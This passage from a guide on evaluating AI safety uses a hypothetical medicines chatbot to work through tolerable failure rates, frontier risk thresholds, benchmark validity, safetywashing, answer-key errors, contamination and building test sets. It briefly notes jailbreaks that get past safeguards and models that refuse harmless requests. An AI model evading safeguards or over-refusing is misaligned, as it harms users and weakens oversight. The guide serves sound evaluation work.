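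Some safety researchers reject such multiplication for AI because they think the method suits parts that break at random, while AI failures arise from interactions between people and software. The paper argues that nuclear plants and aircraft have the same complication, and that engineers there use the estimates for orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. The company receives hundreds of dosing questions every day, so it can at least check its estimate for those against what happens.

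### A tolerable rate for the medicines chatbot

Suppose the medicines company decides to tolerate one dangerous dosing answer in 10,000 conversations. At 20,000 conversations a day, that means two dangerous answers a day. Only conversations about doses can produce such an answer, so the company divides the tolerated rate by the share of conversations that are about doses. If that share is 2%, or 400 conversations a day, the tolerable failure rate among them is 0.0001 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5%.

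A chatbot that handles 96% of dosing questions safely would fall well short. If the test questions were typical of real ones, it would give 16 dangerous answers a day, eight times the limit. A chatbot that handles 98% safely would still give eight a day.

But the 2% may be wrong, and the tolerable rate changes with it:

| Share of conversations about doses | Such conversations a day | Tolerable failure rate | Dangerous answers a day if the chatbot fails on 0.5% |
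|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 200 | 1% | 1 |
| 2% | 400 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 5 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If the true share is 5%, a chatbot that just meets the 0.5% limit gives five dangerous answers a day, and the company cannot discover this from the test. It also needs usage data, so these are as much a part of the evaluation infrastructure as the test questions. The simplest source is a random sample of conversations. If someone reads 1,000 and finds 20 about doses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, so the tolerable rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 0.3%. A cautious company would plan for 0.3%. Before launch there are no conversations to read, so the company would have to run a small pilot or use figures from a similar service, such as a pharmacy's helpline. The share will also change over time, for instance when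 a new weight-loss drug is in the news.

Large developers can count potentially harmful conversations automatically. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses a conversation for potential harm right after answering. On one model, the system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%.

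Errors of this size matter when a category is rare. Suppose the medicines company has a detector that catches 78% of dosing conversations and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If the true share is 2%, it flags 0.78 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.5% of conversations. If the true share is 0.1%, it flags about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true share. The company can correct for this only after people have checked enough conversations by hand to estimate the detector's error rates.

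An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. Suppose 100 of the 400 daily dosing conversations are in Spanish, and the chatbot fails on 0.2% of the English ones and 1.4% of the Spanish ones. It then gives 0.6 + 1.4 = 2 dangerous answers a day and meets the limit, although a Spanish speaker runs seven times the risk of an English speaker. To prevent this, the company should set a limit for each language.

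### Who may accept the remaining risk

Two dangerous answers a day add up to 730 a year. Some users will check with a pharmacist before acting on one, but the decision to accept this risk is still too serious to leave to an engineer trying to meet a launch date. The company should name one person who may make that decision, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, and have a clinician advise them.

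Larger developers have committees for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that the company requires before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. A Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The word "may" leaves unclear whose approval a release needs.

A company that meets its limit still has reason to improve. Ziosi and colleagues describe a common safety engineering principle, which is to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a button that connects users to a pharmacist would cheaply halve the number of dangerous answers, the company should add it even though two a day is within its limit.

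### Limits that frontier developers put in words

Frontier developers seldom state a tolerable rate. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require the developer to add safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers existing chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons, with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 covers novel weapons.

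OpenAI also has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model's capability as High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

These definitions give some idea of how severe an attack would be but not how probable it must be, and CB-1 doesn't specify how much help is significant. Two teams could run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether it had reached CB-1. If they applied the chatbot's 0.5% limit, they might disagree about whether a particular answer was dangerous, but they would agree that 0.8% is too high.

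*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The assessment treats the developer's verbal thresholds as implicit tolerances and recommends stating an explicit maximum, ideally with a probability and a severity. Developers can reasonably reply that a precise figure could imply more knowledge than anyone has. The medicines company can count dosing questions every day, but nobody has a long record of biological attacks involving AI to estimate a rate from. Still, a developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, and stating even a rough range would let outsiders dispute it.

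Ratings in words also make changes hard to judge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic rated the remaining risk as "low" in August 2026, after "very low" in February. Readers learn that the company now considers the risk higher, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

A numerical safety limit is useful only if it is based on a measure of harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Even if laboratories could compare these values, perplexity would not measure how often a model harms people.

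Draft legislation that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers comes closer to a rate. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the government could block a frontier model only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent, and the harm would exceed $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The draft puts numbers on severity, but "foreseeable" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also leaves the probability undefined when it refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

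### Limits set too late or copied from elsewhere

A company should set its threshold before it sees the result. Suppose the medicines chatbot fails on 1.5% of dosing questions, so the 0.5% limit blocks its release. Someone then suggests that only 0.6% of conversations are about doses. This raises the tolerable failure rate to about 1.7%, and the chatbot passes. The lower figure might be right, but nobody would have looked for it if the chatbot had passed the first time.

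To guard against this, the company can write down the tolerated rate, the estimated share and the source of the estimate before the test. If it later finds a reason to relax the limit, the new limit should apply only to the next test, but a stricter limit should apply at once.

Frontier developers have also changed their rules while assessing models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI nevertheless classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* and said that the model needed stronger safeguards.

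Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it could help. Developers do learn things that justify new wording, but outsiders can judge a change properly only if the developer reports the result under both the old and new wording.

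Copying a limit from another product causes a different problem, because the right limit depends on how people use the product. Suppose a company that makes a tool for pharmacists copies the 0.5% limit. If 60% of its conversations concern doses, the limit allows 30 dangerous answers in every 10,000 conversations, thirty times what the medicines company tolerates. Pharmacists would catch many errors that patients would miss, so the limit might still be reasonable, but the company can't know this without doing its own calculation.

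The trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health shows how much usage matters even when two models fail equally often. In scenarios involving suicide attempts that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The paper estimates that this amounts to 46,200 interactions a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, because it assigns ChatGPT 59% of the use and Claude 3%. These figures are rough because they depend on an assumed frequency of use and on a language model as judge, which agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

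Developers also take their standard from other models when they ask only whether a new system adds risk compared with a baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some compare it with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But if the baseline gets worse, risk can grow across the whole industry while every new model passes its comparison. The same could happen within the medicines company if it accepts any update whose failure rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. Eight such updates could raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.07%, whereas a fixed limit of 0.5% would rule out the first increase.

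## Choosing an existing benchmark and checking that it fits

A small company should look for an existing benchmark before it writes its own, since that could save it the work of writing questions and a scoring rule. It will have many to choose from. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 critiques of benchmarking, cites a survey of safety benchmarks in which roughly 46% dated from 2023. As many as 15 new ones came out in the first two months of 2024.

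Yet a developer can go through dozens of these and find none that fits. The review of 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* helps to explain why:

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Only risks that the builders defined in advance | 170 |
| Pass or failure rate as the main or only result | 166 |
| Single exchanges rather than longer conversations | 143 |
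| Definitions based on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Statement of the risks left out | 72 |
| Degrees of severity | 36 |
| Degrees of severity with a principled justification | 14 |

The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and call the counts indicative rather than precise. The figure of 72 also depends on how one reads the paper's reference to benchmarks that specify "the risks they uncover", which in context seems to mean the risks they don't cover.

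The review treats the reliance of 170 benchmarks on predefined risks as a serious blind spot. Of the other 40, most search for new forms of an already understood risk, for example by rewriting prompts automatically until one gets past a safeguard, and only two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. This blind spot matters a great deal to a developer of general models but less to the medicines company, because pharmacists already know about its worst risks, such as ibuprofen taken with warfarin. A benchmark with predefined risks would suit the company well if it covered those risks.

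A bigger obstacle is that 143 benchmarks test only single exchanges. A patient may mention warfarin in her first message and ask about ibuprofen ten messages later, and a single-exchange test cannot show whether the chatbot still accounts for the warfarin.

To narrow its options, the company can check what each benchmark covers, what its score measures, whether its answer key is right, whether the model was trained on its questions, whether anyone maintains it, and whether its terms permit this use.

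### Harms, languages and kinds of system

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate what it covers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to write down what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, examine the questions by hand where possible, and record how the claim relates to their own objective. Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages for running evaluations, come with many public benchmarks installed, which makes the questions easier to examine.

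*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models in ten areas of safety, with 25 prompts per area. One area is unqualified professional advice, which covers medical, psychological, legal and financial advice. If the prompts divide evenly among these four, about six concern medicine, and perhaps none of those concerns drug interactions. A company whose main risk is drug interactions could easily believe that the benchmark covers it if it saw only the words "medical advice" in the description.

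Language narrows the choice further. Contreras writes that most safety tools and benchmarks centre on English and that the vast majority of the 200 or more known safety evaluations use only text. He helped develop the evaluation tool the paper presents, so he has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but Eriksson and colleagues also found criticism of Anglo-centric datasets in the literature. They note that relying on English can count as a fault in the measurement itself, because English then stands in for culture as a whole.

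Translating an English benchmark would solve only part of the company's problem. The common painkiller called paracetamol in Spain is *acetaminofén* in some Latin American countries, so a translator who uses one name leaves the other untested. A translated benchmark would also miss mistakes that English speakers don't make. The Spanish word *once* means eleven, and a patient who reads "once daily" on an American label and asks the chatbot about it in Spanish could be about to take eleven times the prescribed dose. Only someone who knows how these patients live and read is likely to write a question that tests for this.

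The benchmark also has to suit the kind of system. If patients can send the chatbot a photograph of a packet, a text-only benchmark won't show whether the chatbot misreads the label. The company will need a benchmark for AI agents if it later lets the chatbot order refills.

### What a score measures

A benchmark may contain the right questions but score the answers by the wrong standard. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A dosing benchmark has high construct validity if chatbots with better scores give patients fewer dangerous answers.

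Many safety benchmarks count refusals, but a refusal is often the wrong answer for this company. Other scoring rules can miss the harm in less obvious ways. The policy that Contreras used for professional advice forbids medical advice without a clear disclaimer and warns against specific, high-stakes recommendations, so the score would partly measure whether the chatbot protects its maker from complaints. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is generally fine, then adds that it is not a doctor. That answer could pass because it includes the disclaimer, although a separate policy on misinformation ought to catch the error. A correct warning about bleeding could fail if it leaves out the disclaimer.

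*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Most papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and benchmarks of a model's values often targeted ideas such as harmlessness that have no agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

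The review mostly covers benchmarks of ability, so its percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks. Two experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect). Even so, a company has little reason to assume that a benchmark's builder has checked its validity.

Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient source of questions can distort a test. Maths exams taken without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so results on problems borrowed from them don't predict how a model handles awkward numbers. Pharmacy exams may have a similar fault. An exam question normally states every fact the candidate needs, including that the patient takes warfarin. A patient talking to a chatbot may not know that this matters, so a safe chatbot has to ask what else she takes.

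The medicines company can test the benchmark's validity with little effort by deliberately making a worse version of its chatbot. It copies the chatbot, then removes the leaflets on drug interactions and the instruction to warn about them from the copy. After confirming by hand that the copy gives worse answers, it runs both versions through the benchmark. If the scores barely differ, the benchmark doesn't measure what the company cares about.

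### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also measure how capable the model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how often this happened among the models of the time. It first gave each of 26 chat models an ability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was calculated using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results.

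They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
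| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, where the text gives the answer | Social stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, where the text leaves the answer open | Social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

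The maths sections of the two main American college-entrance tests correlate at about 0.82, and TruthfulQA scores correlated with general ability about as strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety, the practice that gave the paper its title.

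A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. A more capable model may be safer in some respects, because it is more likely to know that ibuprofen and warfarin shouldn't be taken together. But a buyer who already knows that the model is capable learns little more from the score. If the medicines company picked a medical exam as its safety test, it would largely be measuring general ability again, since one of the 12 benchmarks used for the ability score was MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

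A low correlation with ability also proves little. Ren and colleagues say it doesn't show that a benchmark is good, and a test with random answer keys would also have a low correlation.

Their models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so the exact figures are out of date. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, have since examined a broader set of 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, with 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, set aside eight that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems, and checked whether the rest ranked the models similarly.

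Their results support part of the earlier claim. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to ability benchmarks than to other benchmarks of the same kind. BBQ accuracy, for example, resembled the results of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The text doesn't settle this, so a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just be bad at noticing what a text leaves open. Ren and colleagues had found that the two kinds of BBQ question relate to ability in opposite ways, which is a good reason not to rely on a combined score. Yet when companies release a model, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they report.

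Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, especially those for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content. Ren and colleagues had not examined this problem. A company therefore can't assume that refusal benchmarks are interchangeable. The disagreement may have a legitimate cause, since "bias" covers several distinct things that needn't be correlated, but a company can't tell from the label alone which of them a benchmark measures.

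Across models, better scores on refusal tests were strongly associated with worse scores on tests of over-refusal, which is the rejection of harmless requests. If the medicines company chooses its model by a refusal score alone, it may well get one that refuses to answer patients' ordinary questions.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks with free-text answers graded by a language model tended to agree with one another whatever they tested. If two such benchmarks favour the same model for the medicines chatbot, the company shouldn't count the results as independent evidence. It also has good reason to avoid multiple-choice questions, because its chatbot writes its answers in full.

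The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, so they aren't specific to one generation. But the study covers only single exchanges that software can score, and it didn't separate out general ability, which may raise results on many benchmarks at once. The patterns could also differ in longer conversations, where a patient's circumstances emerge gradually.

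### Errors in the answer key

Even a well-designed test gives misleading results if its answer key is wrong. Two audits in 2026 found many errors in prominent capability benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix bugs in real software and checks the fixes with automated tests. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

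OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models often failed them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. They made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found flaws in at least 16% of all its problems (0.276 × 0.594). That is still enough to make small differences between leading models meaningless. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken.

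The research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, and published a corrected version in June 2026. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer errors in safety benchmarks, since their answers depend partly on judgement, while mathematics problems have definite answers that experts can check.

Safety benchmarks also rely on an answer key and a grader, so they can contain the same errors, but the more dangerous ones are harder to notice. When a key rejects a correct program, capable models keep failing and somebody eventually asks why. But nobody has a reason to investigate when models pass a medicines benchmark that accepts an outdated maximum dose. Checking only the questions that the chatbot failed will reveal errors that lower its score but miss those that raise it, so a pharmacist should also read a random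 sample of the answers that passed.

These errors matter more when the company's limit is stricter. If the company tolerates a failure rate of 0.5%, the chatbot may fail 5 of 1,000 dosing questions. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, 20 questions are graded unreliably, four times the number of failures allowed. A small spot check can't rule this out. A pharmacist who checks 100 random questions and finds no errors can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%. If the set decides whether the product is released, she should check every question.

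### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. The medicines company can't inspect the training data of another organisation's model, and any public benchmark may be in it. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Contamination can also happen indirectly, because researchers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the rest. Over time their models become suited to that test without necessarily memorising any of it.

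Some builders reduce the risk of contamination by keeping part of the test private. Others add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the benchmark in their data and remove it, though this depends on the developers' cooperation. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST's new testing scheme will run models on hidden datasets. The scheme doesn't cover medicines yet, so the company needs its own way of detecting contamination.

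One way to check whether a chatbot has memorised a benchmark's answers is to write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, and scores dropped significantly on the new version. The medicines company could change the drug, the patient's age or the dose so that the correct answer changes. A chatbot that has memorised the published answer will then tend to give it even though it is now wrong.

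Suppose the chatbot passes 97 of 100 published questions and 88 of 100 new ones. The gap is 9 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With 50 questions of each kind, the margin would be about 10 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. The new questions may also be harder by accident, so a pharmacist should compare the difficulty of the two sets without knowing which is which.

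Contamination affects tests of refusal too. A model may have learnt to refuse the exact wording of a published jailbreak but still comply with a paraphrase. Good scores on old public attacks can therefore overstate how well the model resists jailbreaks in general.

### Upkeep and licences

A benchmark about medicines goes out of date faster than one about arithmetic. Before using it, the company should check when it was last changed, whether there is a record of corrections and whether somebody answers questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* mentions two actively maintained benchmarks, one that draws on current news and forums and another that repeats its human evaluations every two months. If the medicines benchmark isn't maintained, a pharmacist has to check every dose against current guidance, which may take almost as long as writing new questions.

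The company also needs to record what it ran. The review recommends noting the precise model, the access date, the settings, the system prompt, the scoring instructions and the version of any language model used as a judge. With these records, the company can tell whether a later difference in score came from a change in the chatbot or in the test.

Licences can rule out a benchmark that passes every other check. Builders release some datasets for research only, and those terms may not cover a company testing a commercial product. The company can ask the builder for permission, but the builder may not own all the material. If a medicines benchmark contains questions copied from a professional exam, for example, the exam board may still hold the rights. Eriksson and colleagues report that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, when and how. They also cite a finding that more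 than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains.

### Official guidance and checklists

Several organisations have turned checks like these into formal guidance. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which describes the medicines company.

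NIST took comments on the January draft until the end of March. One of them, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), asked the agency to consider the contributors' findings on how reliable AI agents are. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on the draft and still links to it.

The Network also suggests that evaluators check whether a benchmark has enough questions, with enough variety, and whether the questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the systems they want to compare. Evaluators should look for a baseline, such as the score of qualified people, because a score of 10% on its own could be strong or weak. They should also estimate the cost and look for published results to compare with their own.

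This guidance mostly covers tests of ability and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The medicines company can follow the procedure, but the guidance doesn't define a dangerous answer. The Network also warns that deciding to automate the grading can push evaluators towards measuring things that a machine can score easily. The company might then check whether an answer contains the word "doctor" instead of whether a patient would understand the warning.

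Researchers have also written checklists, mainly for people who build benchmarks. BetterBench, by Reuel and colleagues (2024), covers a benchmark's whole life, from design onwards. The checklist by Bean and colleagues focuses on construct validity. Its recommendations are to define what the benchmark measures, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose representative questions, explain any reuse of older data, prepare for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyse errors and justify the link to real use. Someone choosing a benchmark can check its documentation for the same things.

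A benchmark doesn't have to meet every item on such a checklist to be useful, though. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K and find that it lacks an error analysis and is probably contaminated, yet they still judge it generally valid for school maths. A carefully built benchmark of English legal advice, on the other hand, could meet every item and still be useless to a company that answers questions about medicines.

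NIST seems to accept that many organisations won't find a test that fits. In August 2026 it published another draft, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST (2026) invited comments on the draft from business decision-makers and procurement specialists as well as researchers.

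### Three candidates for the medicines chatbot

Suppose the medicines company searches for a day and finds three benchmarks that look promising. All three are hypothetical, but their faults are typical of those described above.

| Check | 2,000 medical exam questions | 250 general safety prompts | 400 harmful requests in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Doses and interactions, in English, with every relevant fact stated | About six medical prompts | Translated requests that any chatbot should refuse |
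| What the score measures | Medical knowledge, and so largely general ability | Compliance with a written policy | Refusal |
| Answer key | Written by examiners, partly out of date | Verdicts of a language model | Never checked by a Spanish-speaking pharmacist |
| Contamination | Very likely | Possible | Likely for the English originals |
| Upkeep and licence | No changes since 2022, any use allowed | Regular updates, paid access | No updates, research use only |

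The company can still use the exam questions to rule out a model that doesn't know basic pharmacology before anyone builds a product on it. Their topics would also remind a pharmacist of interactions she might otherwise forget to test. But the company shouldn't use the questions to choose between two good models, since old answer keys and memorised questions could easily account for a small difference in scores.

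If the score on the general safety prompts falls sharply after the supplier updates the model, that would be a reason to investigate. But the benchmark has so few medical prompts that an unchanged score wouldn't show that the dosing advice is still sound.

The Spanish requests would test whether the chatbot resists misuse in Spanish, which matters because some models are less safe outside English. But the company would need the builder's permission, and it would have to add harmless questions to detect over-refusal.

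A more specialised Spanish medical benchmark may exist, so the company should ask hospitals, universities and pharmacists' associations before it stops looking. A general safety benchmark is very unlikely to include a question from a Spanish speaker on warfarin who wants to take ibuprofen for a sore back, so the company will probably have to write that question itself.

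## Building a test set when no benchmark fits

One question about warfarin and ibuprofen is quick to write, but the medicines company needs several hundred questions, for two purposes. To check that the chatbot gives dangerous answers in no more than 0.5% of dosing conversations, the company needs questions typical of what patients ask. About 600 of these without a single dangerous answer would show that at 95% confidence. To learn how the chatbot fails, the company needs unusually hard questions. It should keep the two sets apart, because the failure rate on a mixture depends mostly on how many hard questions the company happened to write.

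### Where the questions can come from

Once the chatbot has users, its logs are the best source of typical questions. Patients misspell drug names, forget to mention their other medicines and switch between Spanish and English, and an employee who invents questions will miss much of that. But searching the logs is slow. If 2% of conversations concern doses, somebody has to read about 30,000 conversations to find 600 that do. A keyword search is faster but tends to miss the misspelt names. Logs also leave out people who gave up on the chatbot. If its Spanish is poor, Spanish speakers may have stopped using it, so the logs contain few of the questions it handles worst.

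Privacy limits this source too. A message that mentions a rare disease, a small town and a child's age may identify a family even after names are deleted. A pharmacist could rewrite each question, changing the details that don't affect the answer but keeping the misspellings and omissions. The company also has to check that it is allowed to use the conversations for testing, especially if an outside firm will see them.

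Pharmacists can also write questions from scratch, which covers dangers that no patient has raised yet. But their time is expensive, and they will probably mention details that a patient wouldn't, such as kidney function, because they know these matter. The company could have a pharmacist specify the danger and a Spanish-speaking patient phrase the question.

Adapting public questions takes less work. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,692 prompts in a public safety benchmark and used a language model to write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. A search program then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, covering many kinds of harm and including plenty of borderline cases. This works well if the original questions cover the right subjects. If none of them is about drug interactions, rewording them is unlikely to produce one that is. The model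 under test may also have seen the originals in training.

Red-teaming produces questions that at least one system has struggled with. In March 2026, GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, and the data-science platform Zindi invited people to attack language models in African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and the organisers kept about one in ten as tests. Unsafe medical advice accounts for 7.7% of the tests, or roughly 325 across the eight languages. Coverage depends on who takes part. A third of the tests are in Swahili and only 3.2% are in Akan. The attackers' most common technique was role-play, which a patient or worried parent is unlikely to try.

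A language model can write test questions at almost no cost. The tool that Contreras helped develop turns a written policy into test prompts. For most of his ten safety areas, it needed only the policy and a description of the system, but he had to supply handwritten examples for hate speech, copyright and sexual content. For sexual content, he also had to tell the generator not to soften the subject or turn it into fiction. Generated questions raise few privacy problems unless somebody gives the generator real conversations to imitate.

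### What Singapore learned from testing real applications

Singapore has tried this kind of work on products already in use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and were used to summarise documents, extract data, translate, write code and answer questions. Twelve were for internal users and five for people outside the organisation.

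Most of the organisations wanted to test accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and content safety. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check the content safety of public-facing applications. Most often they tested with data made for the application, and many added red-teaming or simulated users to test unusual cases.

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. The AI Verify Foundation adds that computing costs don't seem to have been significant, although participants reported them inconsistently. A firm of 12 people could probably spare one employee for that long. But participants spent so much time deciding what to test that most testers ran only a few hundred cases. If the medicines company tested 300 typical dosing questions and found no failure, it could rule out only a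 failure rate above about 1%, which is twice its limit.

Most participants had trouble finding or generating test data that was realistic, covered unusual cases and anticipated attacks. Confidentiality and privacy rules restricted testers' access to relevant data, system prompts and sometimes the application itself. Without real data, testers need experts to invent convincing substitutes and decide the right answers, and those experts were in high demand. The foundation advises assuming that nobody has the right dataset to hand.

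The pilot has become a permanent programme. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) dates the pilot to February 2025 and its successor's launch to that July. By May 2026, the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Two of the latest 13 cases resemble the medicines chatbot. Changi General Hospital and the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors ask about diagnosis, treatment and medication doses. The technology arm of a Thai bank had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. The medicines chatbot needs a similar test for patients who mix Spanish and English.

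Case studies like these can show the medicines company how others approached testing, but the company can't rerun the hospital's test unless the hospital also shares its questions. General guidance also has gaps. After the pilot, Singapore's regulator consulted on a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the kit covered four risks at that stage: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. If the chatbot gives the correct ibuprofen dose but leaves out the warning about warfarin, it hasn't invented anything, so a test for hallucination could miss the mistake.

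### Signs of a weak test set

A large test set may contain much less information than its size suggests. Contreras gives five sample misinformation prompts that his tool generated. Each names a famous false belief, such as that the Earth is flat or that vaccines cause autism, and asks about it in much the same way. The 20 models he tested averaged 95.7% on misinformation. If the other prompts resembled the samples, that score mainly shows that models can reject myths that are widely rebutted online.

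Questions from one template tend to pass or fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many unrelated questions they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number from each template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. Suppose a model writes 200 dosing questions, 20 from each of ten templates, and the correlation is 0.5. The effective number is 200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19. An engineer who treats these as 200 separate results will be far too confident in the score. Li, Mire and colleagues guarded against this by allowing at most two of their final prompts to come from the same original.

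It is also a bad sign if the builder's own model scores very well on the questions. If the medicines company uses the model behind its chatbot to write the test, the questions will tend to cover interactions that the model already gets right. To check for this, the company can compare several models on the generated questions and on questions written by pharmacists. If its own model does unusually well only on the generated ones, the test is biased towards that model. Keeping only questions that the chatbot has failed creates the opposite bias. Those questions are useful for fixing the chatbot, but almost any other model would look better on them by comparison.

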